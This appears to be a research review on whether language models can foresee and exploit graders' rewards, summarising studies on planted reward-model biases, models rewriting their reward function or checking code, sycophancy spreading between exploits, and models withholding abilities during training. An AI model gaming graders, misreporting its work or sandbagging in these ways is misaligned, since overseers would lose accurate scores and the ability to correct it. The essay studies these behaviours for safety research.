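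The reward for a new combination of familiar steps is harder to predict, because it may not equal the sum of the rewards for each step. Suppose a model has learned that a judge rewards both citations and brevity. If the model has never written an answer with six citations, it can't predict the score by adding the two rewards, since every citation makes the answer longer.

Some strategies have never occurred to the model. For example, Xin found a loophole in a mathematics checker, which accepted large answers that were off by one. A model that didn't know about this tolerance would have no reason to think of exploiting it, so it could neither forecast the reward nor decide not to use the strategy. It could still give such an answer by accident.

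Outsiders often can't tell how new a strategy is to a model, because developers rarely publish all of the model's training text. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing facts and controlling which ones appear in the training text and which ones the model practises using.

### An experiment with 52 invented biases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) invented 52 biases of reward models. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 522,670 documents that described the biases as findings of an Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and to Python code with names like `totalSum` instead of the usual `total_sum`. The documents presented these preferences as errors that users dislike.

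The researchers tested what the model had learned with multiple-choice questions, including some about which of two answers a reward model would rate more highly. On average, the model gave the correct options a probability of 90%, while the original Haiku gave them 42%.

They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other five for testing. Under the held-out biases, reward models supposedly prefer:

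- Spanish answers that contain a colour word
- Chinese answers that compliment the user
- poems followed by extra rhymes about the task itself
- legal discussions that end by urging the user to call 911 if they have witnessed a crime
- environmental discussions that don't mention climate change

To create examples for the model to imitate, the researchers instructed it to maximise its reward-model score and let it plan each response in private. They then removed the instruction and the plan, discarded responses where any held-out bias could have applied, and trained the model on the remaining 74,177. Finally, they ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning with a simulated reward that covered the 47 biases but not the other five.

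They measured the result with a bias exploitation rate:

bias exploitation rate = responses that apply the bias ÷ responses where the bias could apply

If 200 responses contain a recipe and 30 of those recipes include chocolate, the rate for the chocolate bias is 15%. A separate AI model judged whether each bias was applicable to a response and whether the response followed it. The table gives the average rates after each stage, with margins of error of 2 to 4 percentage points.

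| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation training | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original model's rates are above zero because a model can mention a colour in Spanish, or leave out climate change, without having read about any bias. The increase came after the researchers trained the model to exploit the other 47 biases. When they repeated the training without the documents, the average rate for the held-out biases rose only from 17% to 20%, so most of the increase depended on what the model had read.

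Reading the documents had little effect by itself, partly because the researchers put a marker before each one to set it apart from ordinary conversation. When they left the marker out, the model exploited the biases more often at this stage.

The 45% is an average over five very different behaviours. Marks and colleagues plot the rate for each behaviour but don't give the numbers. They also repeated the experiment with two other sets of five held-out biases, which included overusing exclamation marks in Portuguese and introducing a story's characters in alphabetical order. The average held-out rate rose each time, so the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of biases.

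*Diff Mining* (2026) provides separate evidence about the colour-word bias. It analysed a model trained on the same 52 biases, looking for words that the training had made more probable, and found colour words when the input text was Spanish or multilingual. This shows that the model linked colours with Spanish, but it could have learned that link from the documents without expecting any reward for it.

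The researchers also tested biases the model had never read about in training. They gave it several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias, such as a preference for the word "riveting" or for references to Harry Potter. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the model applied the new bias in its answer.

A model might do this because it copies whatever it has just read. To rule that out, the researchers also ran the test with articles that attributed the same preferences to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English. They subtracted the average rate for these four groups from the rate for reward models. The difference was close to zero before the model learned to exploit the 47 biases, and it rose during that training. It also rose, though less on average, in the model that had never read the documents. The researchers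 don't know why.

### What the experiment leaves out

The model learned what reward models prefer from the documents and articles. It had to remember each preference, notice when it applied and act on it, but didn't have to discover any of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence about strategies a model has read about, but provides little evidence about whether a model could work out an unfamiliar grader's preferences.

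The descriptions were also false. Marks and colleagues left real reward models out of the simulated reward because real ones penalise responses that exploit these biases. In ordinary training, the model would often have predicted a reward for responses that were penalised.

The model was also worse at applying the biases than at identifying them. In the imitation examples, which it wrote under explicit instructions to maximise its score, the average trained bias appeared in only 31% of the responses where it could have. The model may have failed to recall some biases, or left some out to avoid spoiling the answer. If it failed to recall them, a model trying to avoid rewarded behaviour would probably miss many cases too.

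The held-out strategies may also not have been completely untried, because the researchers didn't remove responses that contained them during reinforcement learning. For example, if a Spanish recipe included both chocolate and a colour word, the reward for the chocolate could also have strengthened the use of colour words.

The researchers had found a few misclassified imitation examples that applied held-out biases, so they ran a version without imitation training. The held-out rate still rose, so those examples weren't necessary for the increase, but the overlap during reinforcement learning could still be a cause. The researchers suspect that if the model applied trained and held-out biases together, it did so because it associated them all with pleasing reward models. Most documents covered only one bias, so the model had little other reason to connect them.

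### When one exploit leads to another

In other experiments, nobody tells the model what the grader prefers, yet training it on one exploit makes it use others. The model may be predicting that those exploits will be rewarded, or a habit may be spreading without any prediction.

An early example is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of increasingly serious exploits. The resulting models occasionally rewrote their own reward function, which the researchers had not trained them to do. The models might have worked out that this would raise their score or extended a habit of tampering to a new file.

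*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) summarises two studies. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), training on low-stakes exploits led to new kinds of reward hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that reward hacking could coincide with deception and actions resembling sabotage. A model might try a new reward hack because it predicts a reward, but that is a poor explanation for harmful behaviour that earns no reward. A broader change in the model's habits or character could explain both.

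*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) measured how exploits spread between two quite different domains. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training never rewarded sycophancy. Training a model to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%. The model might have inferred that graders in general are easy to fool, or training might have weakened a general reluctance to cheat, and these rates can't distinguish between the two explanations.

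Changing what a model believes about reward hacking does not necessarily stop hacking from leading to wider misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose when models began to hack their rewards, but not in runs where they never did. The researchers trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even under adversarial questioning, but the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. Presenting hacking as acceptable in prompts during training did reduce it. This suggests that the wider misalignment depends on more than what a model says it believes. However, the documents addressed whether hacking is acceptable, not which actions earn reward.

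*Countdown-Code* shows how much a model's choice of exploit can depend on what it has already seen. Models were given an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine numbers to reach a target. All the models could edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file that checked the answer. Of eight models trained directly on this task, only two learned to cheat. The other six improved at the puzzle. They may not have thought of cheating, or may have been unwilling to do it.

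The researchers then had the models imitate about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated. Qwen2.5-7B had not learned to cheat without this step, but with it, the model cheated in 96% of its final attempts, almost always by rewriting the checking function. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B had learned to cheat without any examples. It always cheated by changing the puzzle, usually by replacing the target with a number it could reach.

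Both methods earn the full reward, so a forecast based only on the grader would rate them equally. The larger model chose the kind of cheating in the examples it had imitated, which looks more like a habit that training had amplified than the result of comparing possible rewards. The models' cheating also spread to ordinary programming benchmarks, where an AI monitor flagged programs that special-cased the visible tests. This was a new form of cheating, but the models received no reward for it there, and nobody asked them what reward they expected.

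A better test of foresight would give a model two exploits it has never used, only one of which the new grader rewards. A model with a general habit of cheating should try both, while one that accurately forecasts the reward should favour the rewarded exploit. The news-article test comes closest because it separates reward models from other groups, but the article still supplies the answer.

### Predicting experiments that nobody has run

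Researchers have tested planning without trial more directly by asking language models to predict how well a research idea will work from a description, without running it. This resembles predicting a grader's verdict because the model must predict a score from a plan, but here the outcome depends on how data and code behave.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected 1,585 pairs of ideas from papers and asked models which idea had worked better. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a prediction as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and Wen and colleagues describe off-the-shelf models as no better than random guessing. Random guessing would score 50% only if the guesser kept its choice when the order changed. Guessing afresh each time would score 25%, so the models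 may be slightly better at this task than that description suggests.

Training GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and giving it a search tool for papers raised its accuracy to 77%. On a harder subset of 45 pairs, this system scored 64.4% and panels of human experts scored 48.9%. The researchers also tested it on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, whose results it couldn't have read. It got 21 right (63.6%), but with so few pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 78%.

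The skill doesn't transfer well between fields. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of ideas about language processing. Under the same both-orders rule, it scored 77.1% on new pairs from that field, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, both scored about 46%. The smaller model seems to have learned analogies that work mainly among similar ideas. A model in training might likewise predict the reward for a close variation on a familiar strategy much better than for a very different strategy.

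The newest models can also estimate the size of an effect. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then read the existing program, its score, the proposed idea and the exact code change, and predicted the new score. The researchers excluded 19 ideas because of failed runs or missing predictions, and expressed each score change in standard deviations of the score changes observed on the same task.

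| Model | Variance explained (R²) | Correct direction | Average predicted change per unit of actual change | Average actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

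(The last column is R² divided by the column before it.)

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. For ideas that improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of only about 1.2. Some underestimation is expected, because a forecaster with incomplete information should keep its predictions closer to the average than the real results are. The last column shows that the models' predictions were still too far from the average. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8. A model using such forecasts to choose strategies would therefore tend to overestimate the ideas it rated highly, while still underestimating the biggest successes.

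Accuracy also varied between tasks. Opus 5.5 explained 94% of the variance in a task about identifying toxic comments and 39% in one about identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 81% on one task to 2% on another. A model that couldn't identify which kind of task it faced would have trouble judging how reliable its forecast was. More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Opus 5.5 explained 35% of the variance at the lowest reasoning setting and 49% at the highest.

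An accuracy of 82% is impressive for predicting the results of experiments that nobody has run, but it's too low for a model to reliably withhold an ability, because even rare errors can be enough for the ability to be discovered during training. The task may also have been easier than forecasting advantages, because a forecaster might have been able to tell from an idea's description whether its author meant it to help or hurt, whereas the attempts in a training group usually all aim at the same goal.

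Judging between finished solutions is also difficult. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 18,438 comparisons between machine-learning solutions. Models that also received a verified report on the data picked the better solution 61.5% of the time.

A model can understand how a strategy would work and still be bad at predicting whether it will succeed. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 identified the mechanism behind future scientific advances 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time, which is worse than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no".

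Models may also be unable to identify which of their forecasts are unreliable, in which case they couldn't limit their caution to those forecasts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right between 14% and 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they judged the result to be.

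In all of these studies, the researchers gave the model an idea to judge, so the results apply only to strategies that a model has already thought of or read about.

### A reward the model did not foresee

Suppose a model in training has to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. The reward is the share of ten hidden tests that the program passes. The model correctly predicts that a proper sorting program would score well, as would one that detects the tests or edits the test file. To avoid all three, it writes programs that always return an empty list, expecting them to score zero.

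One of the tests uses an empty list, so each program scores 0.1. The plan still works as long as all eight programs in the group score the same. Then one program returns its input unchanged, so it also passes a test whose list is already in order and scores 0.2. The table shows how training could build on this.

| Programs in the group | Scores | Advantage of the higher-scoring program |
|---|---|---|
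| Seven return an empty list, one returns its input | 0.1 and 0.2 | +2.65 |
| Four return an empty list, four return their input | 0.1 and 0.2 | +1.00 |
| Seven return their input, one makes a single pass through the list | 0.2 and 0.3 | +2.65 |

The program in the last row goes through the list once and swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order. It also passes a test in which only one neighbouring pair is out of place. Repeating the process until nothing changes would sort any list and score 1.0. Training could therefore lead the model to its hidden ability through steps that didn't resemble any strategy it had planned to avoid.

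This outcome isn't certain, because each step depends on a variation appearing by chance. The outcome also depends on partial credit, because a grader that rewarded only programs passing all ten tests would give all the early ones zero.

The model could check each program as it wrote it and ask whether it might pass more tests than an empty list would. That is easier than thinking of every promising program beforehand. But the model would need a good idea of what the hidden tests contain, and it would have to check even outputs that don't look like attempts to succeed. EleutherAI found that most early exploits involved no reasoning about exploiting, which suggests that models often produce rewarded outputs without recognising them.

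Models can miss a reward because they too rarely produce the behaviour that earns it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training with judges that had planted biases. Models learned to exploit a bias towards particular wording and a bias towards self-praise on both datasets. In two other settings, they never learned to exploit the planted bias. The researchers suspect that the behaviour was too rare there for models to discover it without many more training steps. If the models had foreseen the reward, they could have tried the behaviour on purpose, but they may have had no evidence that the bias existed.
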